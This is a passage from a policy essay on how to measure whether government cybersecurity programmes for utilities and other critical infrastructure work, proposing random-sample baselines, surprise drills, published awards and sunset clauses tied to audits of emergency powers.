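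Even measures of time can mislead. Suppose a utility fixes a flaw on six of its ten machines in five days and leaves the other four open all year. Its average time to fix is five days because the calculation leaves out the four open machines, but the ten machines were exposed for an average of 149 days. Officials should therefore count every affected machine, starting from the day the flaw becomes public rather than the day the utility records it.

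The number of attacks is a poor measure of whether a programme works because destructive attacks are rare. Suppose a sector has a 20% chance of a major attack each year, and officials think it equally likely that their programme has halved that chance or had no effect. The chance of a year without a major attack is 90% if the programme works and 80% if it doesn't, so one such year should raise their confidence only from 50% to 53%. They would need about 25 in a row to reach 95%, and by then the attackers and the equipment would have changed. An attack does not prove that the programme has failed either, particularly if the operator recovers in an hour.

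A survey can give an answer much sooner. If 30% of 200 randomly chosen utilities have a controller on the open internet, and a year later only 15% of another 200 do, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The August letter suggests measuring how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Drills can test the last two.

A workable baseline would take a random sample of a few hundred operators, including small ones, before most of the money is spent. Independent testers would record:

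- the share of operators with control equipment that outsiders can reach from the internet;
- how many days dangerous flaws stay open, including those that nobody has fixed;
- the time between an official warning and the operator's response;
- the hours staff need to restore a service from backups in a drill;
- how long the operator can run without outside connections.

They would repeat the tests every six months and publish totals for each sector without naming the operators. If more utilities want help than the engineers can reach, officials could choose the first group by lottery and compare it with those still waiting. This would separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes, such as a manufacturer's automatic update. The most vital sites should stay outside the lottery, because the harm from delaying their repairs could outweigh the value of the evidence.

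Operators will try to look good in any test that affects their funding. A utility that knows the date of a drill can bring in extra staff, so officials should run some drills at short notice, with safety precautions agreed beforehand. They should also avoid punishing honest poor results in the first round, because that would give utilities a reason to refuse the testers.

### Waste, favouritism and powers that stay

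CISA paid extra to attract and keep cybersecurity experts, but wasted some of the money on employees without critical cybersecurity skills. Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025) reports that nearly half of CISA's staff were in the scheme when the administration decided to end it. Ending it stopped the waste but also cut the pay of the specialists the agency most needed to keep.

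Agencies can also divert emergency money from its original purpose. In 2020 Congress put $1 billion into the Defense Production Act's fund as part of its pandemic relief. The Pentagon spent most of it on defence suppliers, including makers of aircraft parts, while hospitals were short of masks. The Pentagon said that the pandemic had damaged those suppliers too and that it had told Congress about its plans. A cyber fund with a purpose as broad as "resilience" would allow similar arguments and make it easier to reward political allies. If the government published its criteria and a list of awards, delaying entries where a site's name is sensitive, outsiders could check whether the money went to those who needed it.

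Emergency powers last for a similar reason, because the threat that justified them never clearly ends. President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, mainly to impose sanctions, and presidents of both parties have renewed it since. The TSA's pipeline directives are a milder case. The agency may skip public consultation when it has to act immediately, but that justification is weaker after five years of renewals than it was in 2021. The TSA had hoped to finish a permanent rule by September 2024 but published only a proposal that November. A permanent rule would have no end date, but operators and the public would have had a chance to comment on it.

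End dates work only if renewal takes some effort. Congress has extended the Defense Production Act so often that its expiry date mostly leads to a vote rather than a review. Audits provide better information, as the pipeline audit did, but agencies can ignore them. By May 2024, according to Sherman, agencies had not fully carried out 64 of the 126 recommendations GAO had made since 2010 on protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents can also remove some auditors, and Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. GAO, which works for Congress, is better protected.

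Courts can act quickly when a rule is public and somebody is willing to sue, as EPA found. They are a weaker check on a secret request to an AI developer that depends on the government for licences and contracts, because the developer may prefer to comply and the public may never learn of the request. Judges could hear such cases in private and publish a summary afterwards.

Congress could also tie the end date of an emergency power to the audit. The power would lapse unless the agency had published its baseline results and GAO had reported on them at least 60 days before the renewal vote.
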